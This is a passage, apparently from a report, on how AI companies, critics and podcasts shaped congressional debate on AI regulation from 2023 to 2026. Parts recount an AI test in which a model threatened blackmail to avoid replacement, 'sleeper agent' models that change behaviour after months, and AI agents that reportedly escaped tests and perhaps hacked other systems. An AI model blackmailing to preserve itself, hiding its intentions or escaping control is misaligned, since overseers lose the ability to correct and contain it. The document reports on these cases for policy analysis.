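Altman's word "disastrous" got most of the attention. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted it with his earlier support for licensing, which is a fair comparison. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) went further, reporting that Altman had rejected proposals for developers to vet their own systems before release. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), doesn't support that reading. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, had asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union with a government-run "heavy handed prior approval" process. Altman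 said it would be disastrous, then talked mostly about training data, chips and data centers. Later in the hearing he praised outside testing.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether the companies could regulate themselves. Altman said no, and that some policy was good. But "as I have learned more about how the world works," he said, he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. His example was Europe, where OpenAI often launched new products late because of the approval process. He also told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that he couldn't imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules and wanted one "light touch" federal framework.

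The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford contrasted the two appearances and asked what had changed. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Another possible reason is that the licenses Altman proposed in 2023 would have put little burden on OpenAI at the time. By 2025 he expected to build artificial general intelligence within four years, so a license would have applied to his next products.

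The other witnesses also opposed prior approval, but some wanted Congress to act. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reminded senators that the United States had never passed a national privacy law, and that most large American companies now follow Europe's. He thought the same would happen with AI if the United States had no regulatory model of its own to offer. When Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, three of the four witnesses said yes. Altman said he didn't think it was needed, though it could help.

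Cruz wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet. He said that in 1998 Congress had enacted a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. The original moratorium lasted three years, though Congress kept renewing it, and it barred certain taxes rather than safety or consumer rules. Cruz also said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated," but the legislature had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it.

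### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

Three days after the hearing, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of Trump's budget bill. One clause would have barred states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

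Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress usually replaces the state rules with federal ones, but this clause came with no federal rules, so people called it a moratorium. It would have suspended existing state laws as well as new ones.

Republicans put the ban on enforcing state AI laws in the budget bill because a budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. However, everything in a budget bill is supposed to affect federal spending or revenue, and the ban does not obviously do either.

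On May 21 an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) lists witnesses from the US Chamber of Commerce, the investment firm General Catalyst, the free-market R Street Institute and the AI Now Institute. Only the AI Now Institute was likely to oppose the ban on state AI laws. Adam Thierer of R Street had proposed a similar pause in 2024, which he called a "learning period." In his statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony* (Thierer, 2025), he told members that American AI innovators were "getting squeezed." Republicans on the subcommittee criticized Europe's AI Act and said the country had to stay ahead of China.

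The House passed the budget bill the next morning by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, which would have failed without her support. She said in June that she had not known the AI clause was in it and would have voted no if she had.

### Who lobbied the Senate

The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the ban on state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Commerce also supported it. They argued that small companies could not follow dozens of conflicting laws, and that the resulting delay would help China.

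The opponents were a more varied group. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators wrote to Congress against the clause. Child safety groups, labor unions and musicians opposed it, as did safety advocates such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Late in June, 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to remove it. Conservative talk radio and podcast hosts also attacked it.

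Anthropic broke with the other large developers. In a New York Times essay on June 5, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that was changing so quickly. He wanted a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. He could accept such a law replacing state laws on the same subject, but he objected to removing the state laws before Congress had passed it.

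In the Senate, Cruz had to connect the ban to the budget, so he proposed that states enforcing their AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. After disputes over how much of the existing $42 billion program was at stake, he narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what may go into a budget bill, allowed this version.

Marsha Blackburn was still opposed. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had pressed Altman about songwriters' rights in 2023. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said companies would use this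 phrase to challenge the laws the deal was meant to protect.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day. Early on July 1, during an all-night session, she offered an amendment to remove the ban, and it passed 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

### Why a well-funded request failed

The lopsided vote overstates the opposition. Once the compromise collapsed, the clause was going to lose, and Cruz and his allies had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. No vote showed how many senators would have voted for the five-year version if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

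The ban's breadth created much of the opposition to it. Companies mainly complained about state rules on developing models, but the clause also covered laws on chatbots for children, faked sexual images, hiring software and singers' voices. Each of those laws had defenders, some of whom had no interest in frontier AI. A narrower clause would have given Blackburn and the governors less reason to object.

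The companies also offered little in return for the ban. A member who voted for it would have had to tell constituents that their state could not enforce its AI laws and that Congress had not written any of its own. When Cruz added the broadband condition to satisfy the budget rules, he gave rural states a second reason to object.

The narrow Republican majority also gave a single determined senator more power than usual. Republicans had 53 senators, and several of them disliked other parts of the budget bill, so party leaders could not risk losing anyone over a clause that had little to do with the budget. The bill passed later on July 1 only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

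The result also fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. Cruz and the companies both wanted the ban on state AI laws. Blackburn had a state law to defend and an influential music industry at home. Anthropic's opposition made it harder to present the ban as something the whole industry needed, but state officials and child safety groups probably mattered more to Republican senators.

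### Questions about loss of control

Six days before the Senate vote, members of both parties at a House hearing asked whether people might lose control of advanced AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). That subject had barely come up in the fight over state laws. The committee had been set up to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and most of the June 25 hearing was about chips, energy and the copying of American models.

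Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip of a rogue AI army from the *Matrix* films. He said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe," and that he was working on a bill to require this. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about systems that would soon do their own research and write their own rules. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI by losing control, leaving everyone to deal with it. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, but the answers Clark filed in September were to questions from two other members.

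The fullest warning came from Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He described two races: the familiar contest with China for wealth and military power, and a race of "humanity against time" to avoid losing control of superintelligence. Beall wanted a classified federal program to test for that risk. He also thought the United States should consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

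Clark, who testified alongside Beall and the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. He expected that companies could build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer had behaved similarly in tests, but so far only in extreme, artificial situations.

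Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. "You shouldn't be worried," Clark answered, explaining that AI companies research this risk, publish their work and increasingly collaborate with the government on it. Dunn then asked about models that behave well for months before changing. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" were possible and very hard to detect, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for them. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better.

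Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk AI, even if the checkers only confirmed that a company was following its own standards. Clark said it was "too early." He wanted government and industry to agree on the tests first, ideally within a year, and then consider whether voluntary testing was enough.

That answer was a change in Anthropic's position. In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate to require safety tests before release, though he admitted the science was immature. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Clark's own timetable. If agreeing on tests took until mid-2026 and powerful AI might arrive that winter, Congress would have had about six months to write and pass a law.

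### Did Clark hold back?

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, credited Clark with making many helpful points well. But he accused Anthropic of knowing the situation was worse than members realized and hiding this for strategic reasons. He thought Clark should have answered Khanna with a plain yes. He also objected to Clark's replies about jobs. Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but when Khanna and Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about employment, Clark mostly recommended collecting more data.

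Clark's later words give the charge some support. In the October essay that Sacks attacked, first given as a speech, Clark said that Anthropic was growing powerful systems it did not fully understand. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* quotes a comparison of his that was stranger than anything he told the House committee. He likened AI development to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and announces that it is a hammer.

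The best defense of Clark is that he volunteered the most alarming evidence of the day. He described the blackmail experiment in his opening statement and gave a date for powerful AI that was only 18 months away. When Moran asked about automated research, Clark said that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. Anthropic had published its experiments, and Dunn had read about one in Clark's newsletter. Dunn's question was also partly about his own computer and bank account, and a calm answer was defensible for the models of 2025. If Clark had sounded panicked, he might have lost an audience that had come to talk about China.

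This reply addresses the claim that Clark concealed facts, but not his reasoning. Publishing research on a dangerous behavior informs people about it but doesn't stop it. Clark's own account of sleeper agents was a reason to doubt that testing would catch every problem. His strongest reassurance, that "we can manage it at home" but not in China, had very little support. Mowshowitz agreed with Clark that researchers should keep publishing and should study Chinese models, but noted that this didn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry.

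Test results in the appendix to Clark's written testimony complicate the contrast between the countries. Anthropic put 24 expert questions about biological weapons, which specialists considered concerning, to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, and it refused only four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, or about half. On separate tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. The Chinese model had weaker safeguards, but the American one would be much more capable of dangerous work if its safeguards failed. Clark acknowledged in September that the R1 models lacked abilities that would create materially new national security risks.

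The companies also used competition with China to support incompatible requests. In May, Smith and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, had cited it in arguing for selling American technology more widely abroad, although both accepted some controls. Clark cited it in arguing for keeping more chips out of China, and Altman cited it in arguing against regulation. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked Clark whether safety would slow the country down, and Clark compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which had helped carmakers sell more cars. Mahnken told Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the United States down.

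### Whether to trade state laws for federal rules

The hearing also touched on the moratorium, which was still before the Senate. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether a patchwork of state laws would hold the country back. Beall said that ideally Congress would pass federal guardrails and preempt the states at the same time. Clark wanted a federal framework too, but told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that without one the country should keep the option of acting at the state level.

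After the Senate vote, safety advocates argued over whether to seek such a deal themselves. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought they should do so soon. Leicht expected that as more voters paid attention to AI, worries about children and jobs would crowd out worries about catastrophe. He also expected new industry-funded super PACs to frighten members of Congress. For both reasons, he thought safety advocates would have less bargaining power each year. He and Ball proposed accepting broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning allies who cared about other harms.

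Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, called this a terrible idea. He doubted the threat from the super PACs because there was little evidence that a similar cryptocurrency group had decided elections. He thought the deal couldn't pass, since an ordinary bill would need 60 senators, Democrats would demand exceptions for more and more state laws, and each exception would lose Republican votes. He also argued that if safety advocates abandoned the unions and child safety groups that had helped defeat the moratorium, they would have trouble finding allies in the future.

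Hashim did support a smaller trade. Congress would require transparency from frontier developers and give the federal testing center a permanent legal basis, perhaps with a system of required tests. In return, it would preempt state laws on those subjects only. His proposal was close to what Amodei had said in June that he could accept.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether safety advocates would gain or lose influence over time. A poor deal in 2025 might have been better than none later if their influence was about to shrink, but they had good reason to wait if growing public concern about AI was going to strengthen them. Leicht's case also depended on whether industry supporters could deliver the votes for their half of the bargain, and the next two months gave some evidence that they couldn't.

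### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members are reluctant to vote it down over one clause. But unlike the budget bill, it needs support from both parties in the Senate. State officials, child safety groups and some Republicans objected again, and in early December House leaders gave up on including preemption.

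The defense bill that Congress passed did contain other rules on AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies must track how safe, effective and fair their AI models are, and may not make vendors alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint. In the same month, a House subcommittee approved 18 bills on children's online safety, some of them about chatbots. Leicht had predicted this kind of shift in attention.

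On December 11, Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband money for states with such laws, the same kind of pressure that Cruz had tried to write into the budget bill. Sacks said the administration would leave child safety laws alone, apparently in response to Blackburn's earlier objections. The order also called for a legislative proposal, because a president can't cancel state laws by executive order.

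Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made that point immediately and said his state would keep regulating AI. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the order "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted. Civil liberties groups pointed out that Congress had now rejected the same idea twice. Even an order that loses in court can have an effect, because a state legislature may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or protect its broadband funding.

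Congress took up the order in January 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, testified to the House about the AI action plan. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Democrats attacked the administration's campaign against state rules. By June, Obernolte and Trahan had included a preemption clause in their own draft, this time with federal safety rules.

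## Podcasts and public statements as a route to lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress also hear about AI risk on podcasts, in newsletters and on livestreams. Some members host these programs, and others appear as guests. Executives, officials and critics of the industry use them to speak to voters, and any lawmaker or aide can listen. Because the programs are recorded, they are much easier to study than private meetings, although it is rarely clear from the recordings which members were listening.

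### How a podcast differs from a hearing

At a hearing, each member usually gets about five minutes to question several witnesses. In June 2025, Tokuda's time ran out before Clark could answer her. A podcast guest can talk to one host for an hour or more, long enough to explain an unfamiliar argument and answer some objections.

A podcast guest also chooses the host. Amodei had no such choice in July 2023, when Senator Hawley asked him about Google's stake in Anthropic, a relationship Palazzolo covered in *Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship*. A podcast host can avoid such a subject, and may want to if the show depends on well-known guests.

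Podcast guests take no oath and rarely face legal trouble for exaggerating, whereas a witness who knowingly lies to a congressional committee can go to prison. Guests also don't have to report the conversation as lobbying.

Members of Congress often can't get executives to testify under oath, but they can start a podcast without the House Speaker's permission. In August 2026 House Democrats, including Greg Casar of Texas, wanted the heads of AI companies to testify, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it. As Stanciuc reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026), they sent OpenAI written questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape.

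### Lawmakers as hosts

On his podcast, Hold These Truths, Texas Republican Dan Crenshaw interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The episode came out on July 13, 2023, twelve days before Amodei's Senate testimony. Yudkowsky described tiny robots that copy themselves and rogue programs that blackmail people. They also discussed China, an international coalition to rein in AI, and what Congress could do first.

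In 2025, Clark told a House committee that Anthropic's own model had attempted blackmail in a test, something that had sounded far-fetched in 2023. The tiny robots are still speculation. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about AI catastrophe, linked to the episode as late as the autumn of 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was in the minority and could not schedule a hearing. On April 29, 2026, he instead livestreamed a 75-minute discussion from the Capitol. His guests were Max Tegmark of MIT, the Montreal computer scientist David Krueger and, by video from China, the researchers Zeng Yi and Xue Lan.

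Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four of Sanders's guests agreed that such warnings were not overstated. Tegmark thought the risk of civilizational collapse from unregulated AI was probably much higher than 20 percent. These are personal judgments, and Sanders had invited nobody likely to dispute them. Xue, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, disputed the common belief in Washington that the United States and China are in a race, and said both countries would benefit from safety research.

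Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. That was an overstatement, since Amodei had testified at a Senate hearing in 2023 and Schumer had held a forum on "doomsday scenarios," though neither event led to a law.

On September 15, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted the video *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* in his newsletter (Schiff, 2026). He told subscribers that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity within a decade, and he urged Congress to regulate it. Both executives had just spoken publicly about the danger, and Amodei published an essay on it that month.

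### Lawmakers as guests

In 2023, Politico's podcast *Playbook Deep Dive* introduced Obernolte as the person other members turned to for answers about AI. He and the host, Ryan Lizza, discussed the prospects for regulation and whether Congress could soften the effects of widespread white-collar job losses. An appearance like this can build his reputation, because journalists and colleagues who hear that other members consult him have a reason to do the same.

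Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who is studying AI at George Mason University, appeared on the podcast Practical AI in May 2024 and again in the spring of 2026. The host, Chris Benson, is an AI engineer at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. Beyer said he had assumed that passwords and other defenses would hold until quantum computers arrived, but that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed his mind. He called for an international agreement on AI, like a new Geneva Convention, that would include China.

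Beyer had more time than a hearing allows to explain his mixed position on state laws. He sympathized with Obernolte's worry that Virginia, California and Texas would all write different rules. But by his count, Congress had acted on only one of about 80 recommendations from a bipartisan House task force, by passing a law against fake sexual images. He thought Congress should not block state efforts until it had done more itself.

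Beyer also made mistakes that Benson didn't correct. He said Amodei had predicted the loss of 25 or 50 percent of white-collar jobs within two to five years. Amodei's 2025 warning was about half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, a much smaller number. Beyer also seemed to confuse two California bills, saying he believed the governor had vetoed or amended the one that became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

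Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican who founded a software company, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in March 2026 that Congress was "behind the curve" and that many members didn't understand what AI would mean for the subjects their committees handle (Frazier and Begich, *How To Use, Govern, And Lead On AI?*, 2026). He thought aides were adopting AI tools faster than members and then telling their bosses about them. His office had built a training program for other offices.

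Begich also promoted Alaska as a site for data centers because of its cold weather and plentiful unused natural gas. He and the host, Kevin Frazier, hardly mentioned the dangers of advanced AI when they discussed Congress. Frazier, who is also a fellow at a pro-technology think tank, said he liked to give demonstrations that show people how boring AI is and that it won't "cause the end of humanity." Begich did not discuss the point. Crenshaw had spent an episode on the possibility that AI could end humanity, so a member's choice of podcast can determine which risks the audience hears about.

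### Executives, officials and critics

David Sacks had an unusual advantage with the media because he kept co-hosting the podcast *All-In* while working at the White House. In late 2025 the New York Times examined whether his technology investments conflicted with his job advising Trump on AI. Sacks declined to speak to NPR about it but answered the accusations on his own show, according to Michigan Public (2025). He said he had sold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outside reporter was there to ask about the investments he had kept.

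Altman has used podcasts to raise problems that a law could fix. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that conversations with ChatGPT have no legal privilege, so a court can order OpenAI to produce them. *Sam Altman warns your private ChatGPT chats can be subpoenaed* (Gülen, 2025) also reported that Altman was worried about government surveillance. A new privilege would protect users and spare OpenAI from handing over their chats in lawsuits.

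Four months later the Stanford researcher Jennifer King told a House subcommittee that health privacy law does not cover what people tell general-purpose chatbots. Nothing in the summary of her testimony, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025), suggests that Altman's podcast remarks put the subject on the agenda, and the growing use of chatbots for mental health support was reason enough for a hearing.

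Executives also speak to the press on the way to private meetings. When Altman visited Congress in July 2026, weeks after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test, a reporter asked whether the company might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," Altman replied. When the reporter asked whether OpenAI was looking into those systems, Altman said "Thank you" and moved on, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. Members could question him further in private, but the public can't learn whether they did. Jensen Huang was in Washington the same week to see the Commerce Secretary. In a video on social media, he talked about new factories and the jobs they would create.

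Amodei tends to publish long essays. One came out on June 10, 2026, together with Anthropic's policy proposals and a $200 million commitment to research on AI and jobs. The Senate Banking Committee was due to hold a hearing on AI and affordability the next morning (PBS News, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*, 2026). An earlier essay came out about two weeks before a private meeting in February, at which Amodei was to discuss AI policy with the committee's Republicans (Rabello, *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*, 2026). An essay can prepare members for such a meeting, but the timing alone doesn't prove that Anthropic planned it.

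Critics of the companies repeat the companies' own words. During the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck interviewed Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. Harris borrowed the image of a "country of geniuses" in a data center from Amodei's essay about AI's benefits. He asked listeners to picture ten million digital workers of Nobel Prize ability appearing on the world map overnight, and said this would be a major security threat. In the transcript, titled *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?*, he also described Anthropic's blackmail experiment and said the model had made the threat in 96 percent of cases.

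Harris mentioned that the company and its emails were simulated, but he still suggested, more strongly than Clark had to the House committee, that models were already fighting to survive. Beck's listeners included many conservative voters, whose senators were then deciding what to do about the moratorium.

Some shows aim at policymakers directly. American Compass, a conservative think tank, describes its podcast as a help to policymakers and the public. It invited Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for an episode called *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*

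### Public remarks that members quoted

Members of Congress sometimes quote a public remark in a letter or speech, which lets readers trace it from the speaker to Congress. In 2025, for example, Dunn asked Clark questions that drew on something he had read in Clark's newsletter.

The footnotes in Elizabeth Warren's January 2026 letter to Altman show which public statements she drew on. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing data center chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she said, "Exactly." After an outcry, Altman posted that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. Warren (2026) quoted both of them and asked when the company would seek or accept public money.

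Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House in writing for loans and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including production of the electrical equipment that data centers need, but the outcry came after the interview. Warren cited both the request and Friar's remark to Congress. She was worried about a taxpayer bailout, not dangerous AI.

Sanders built much of a Senate speech on February 25, 2026, around executives' statements (Congressional Record, 2026). He quoted Elon Musk as saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs, and Bill Gates, who had predicted on *The Tonight Show* a year earlier that humans "won't be needed for most things." He also quoted Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders conceded that they might be exaggerating but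 thought senators should listen carefully.

He had also used the Musk and Gates quotations in an op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. In the speech, he concluded that Congress should ban new AI data centers until it understood the consequences. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the executives had given him free material for a bill against their own interests.

Sanders also exaggerated one of the quotations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two numbers and told the Senate that AI would have 100 times the impact, although a faster change is not necessarily a bigger one.

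In August 2026, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, quoting each company's published pledges to pause and telling them to "stand by your words" (Sanders, 2026). ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* reported that he also read the letter aloud in an Instagram video.

The quotations were damaging, but the pledges had conditions. Meta, for example, had promised to stop only if a model both reached a critical level of risk and the company could not reduce that risk. Sanders declared that AI had reached the critical threshold, but The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) pointed out that the companies' policies leave that decision to the companies. The article also noted that OpenAI had just slowed the release of its next model because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities, so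 at least one company could say it was following its policy.

### Amodei on the chance of disaster

Amodei has described the danger of AI differently to different audiences. The table compares his 2023 Senate testimony with what he said less than three months later on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a technology podcast, and what he wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes the essay, which is about 20,000 words long.

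| Setting | Date | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony | July 2023 | A "substantial risk" that AI would soon make many more people capable of a biological attack; long-term dangers "at least potentially real"; no overall percentage |
| Podcast | October 2023 | A 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Essay | January 2026 | Humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power," and whether it is mature enough is "deeply unclear"; no overall percentage |

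He has since publicly put the chance that AI goes "really badly" at 25 percent, the top of that range, according to StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a summary of a podcast series.

The testimony's phrase "at least potentially real" sounds much milder than the podcast estimate of up to a one in four chance. The two don't describe quite the same thing, since the podcast estimate covered any civilization-scale catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse. Still, a senator who read only the testimony could have concluded that Amodei considered the worst outcomes remote.

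The testimony was more useful in other ways, because it named a particular danger, explained how AI might contribute to it and gave a date. Congress could check that forecast and write a rule about it. The percentage was Amodei's personal guess. Nobody can calculate it from data, and a legislator who accepted it would still not know what to require of a developer.

At a New York City Council hearing on October 5, 2026, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath about the risks of AI. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a cataclysm and called their answers "troubling at best." According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

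Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, instead of Amodei. An employee under oath has good reason not to give a figure that lawyers could later quote in a lawsuit. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was less cautious and told the council he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

### AI and political ambition

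Members of Congress may go on podcasts to be heard rather than to learn. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes AI as a quick way for politicians to become better known and gain standing in their parties. Members had introduced hundreds of AI bills by July 2026, though few had passed.

Obernolte became policy chair of the House Republicans in 2026. His predecessor, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, endorsed him partly because few members know much about AI. Obernolte told NOTUS he hadn't really thought about whether the subject had helped his career. Trahan, his partner on the FRONTIER Act, said "good politics is being responsive to the people you represent." She was planning to run for a House Democratic leadership post.

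Casar expected AI to be a decisive issue in the 2028 presidential election. Axios reported in January 2026 that Hawley, who may run for president in 2028, was betting that worries about children, jobs and electricity bills could turn Republicans against the large technology companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, campaigned on regulating AI but lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026.

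A member can be both ambitious and sincerely concerned, and Lofgren offered another explanation, that constituents keep asking about AI. But ambition affects how much one can learn from public appearances. A member who wants attention has a reason to repeat the most dramatic version of what an executive said, and may have settled on a position long before the interview.

### A survey of members' statements

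*What Washington Says About AGI*, published on the forum LessWrong on January 16, 2026, tried to find out what every member of Congress had said about advanced AI. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The post compared the scores with ratings of how liberal or conservative each member is. The project cost about $300.

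Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The author concluded that roughly 20 members took human-level AI seriously and listed 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. According to the author's notes, seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. The members most worried about a threat to humanity were more often Democrats. Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training: Lieu, Beyer and Bill Foster, an Illinois physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s.

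The June 2025 House hearing at which Clark testified probably affected the list. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that members at the hearing showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. Three of those members, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda, are among the 21 on the list, and Tokuda was included on the basis of very few statements.

The author called the survey's scores noisy and acknowledged writing much of the code with AI and little checking. The author verified the quotations printed in the article and many others, and found at least one small mistake in the data. Nobody scored the members independently for comparison. The article gives no cutoff score for the list of 21, so another reader of the same quotations might have drawn up a different list.

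It is also hard to tell why 151 members are missing. Some may have said nothing about AI, and others may have spoken in a local interview or a closed meeting that Claude could not find. The method favors members who talk to the media a lot. The count also predates Anthropic's disclosure of what Mythos could do and the escapes of AI agents that summer, so the number of members who had spoken about AI was probably higher by the end of the year.

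A reader who works in politics raised a more basic objection in the comments. Members can say they are worried about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw they can cite. The reader advised comparing what members say with how they vote.

### Whether podcasts change votes

No study has measured whether hearing a podcast changes how a member of Congress votes on AI. Congress has held few votes to study, and in the best-known one, senators voted 99–1 against the moratorium, which leaves almost no difference between them to explain. Daniel Schiff's Twitter study could not separate the public's influence on members from the influence of the news, and a study of podcasts would have the same problem.

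The remaining evidence is people's own accounts, which are weak evidence. Beyer said that Mythos had changed his view of cybersecurity, but he was describing news about a model, not something he had heard on a show. Randan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for safeguards, told Shapira that she had paid little attention to the subject two years earlier, but that articles and podcasts about superintelligence had alarmed her so much that she wanted to tell everyone. Her husband became the group's chief executive, and she now leads its work with religious communities.

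Steinhauser's account suggests an indirect route, in which a podcast recruits an advocate who then meets members of Congress in person. But she is not a lawmaker, and people often misremember what changed their minds. A politician's account is harder to trust, because saying that you studied the evidence is more flattering than mentioning a poll or a donor.

Executives' public warnings in September 2026 got the attention of members such as Schiff, but Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement on what to do. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence." Members can believe that AI is dangerous and still disagree about state laws, liability or which agency should be in charge.

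OpenAI had reached a similar judgment that spring about its public proposals for sharing the economic gains from AI. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was promoting them mainly in the states, where they had a better chance of becoming law, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

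## Lobbying budgets and election spending, 2025 to 2026

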